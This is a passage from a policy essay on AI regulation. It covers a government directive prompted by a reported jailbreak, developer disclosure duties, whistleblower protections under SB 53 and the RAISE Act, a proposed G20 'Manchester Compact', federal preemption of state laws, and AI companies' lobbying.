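Export controls were a poor fit for the danger, though, because they depend on who uses a product. The directive barred a French hospital's security team from using the models but not an American criminal. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, writes that the dispute was about a report of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, which outside experts said worked on every frontier model. He says the government later restricted OpenAI's models too. If the experts were right, officials had first acted against one company over a problem that the whole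 industry shared. Parekh also points out that Amodei had asked the government to block dangerous AI only days before it acted against his company.

Better information might have led to a better order. A government that wants to judge a model before release depends heavily on the developer for test results, known weaknesses and the reasons for any safeguard. Officials learned of the December 2026 cryptographic flaws from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that says safety is the government's job but keeps quiet about a danger makes that job much harder. Giving the state the final decision therefore makes the developer's duty to explain more important.

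Governments can reduce this dependence by examining models themselves, as the Commission can, and by protecting employees who report dangers. SB 53 protects only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous reporting channel, and no frontier developer may punish them for going to the authorities. A researcher like Jacob Coxon, who trained models before he resigned from Anthropic in protest, would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

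On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could address the complaint that restraint in one country only helps the other. Someone in each country would also have to check that its own companies comply with the principles. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee called for such a law in September. Britain will be in a weak position to ask other countries for mandatory disclosure if it doesn't require it itself.

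### The fight over state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

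The 2026 proposals offered something in exchange for overriding state laws. In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

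A single federal rule has advantages, since a model released in California is released everywhere, and 50 different reporting forms would not make anyone safer. Whether it would improve on the state laws depends on what it contains. A federal power to stop a dangerous release would be much stronger than anything in SB 53. But three years with no state laws and only a weak federal substitute would be a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months.

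AI companies have lobbied for and against these bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project were the advocacy groups behind SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. Anthropic endorsed that bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government.

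OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, but it must still obey the act itself.

The dispute over New York's law spread to elections. When Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, a political fund called Leading the Future campaigned against him. The fund started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

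Some of this opposition is consistent with the claim that competition prevents companies from acting alone. OpenAI's request to count the EU code would have kept a common rule and reduced paperwork. Trying to defeat a disclosure law that binds every large rival equally is harder to reconcile with the claim, because such a law removes the disadvantage companies say they would face by acting alone. Anthropic's support is easier to reconcile with it, but SB 53 required fewer changes from Anthropic than from its less open rivals, because Anthropic already published much of what the law requires.
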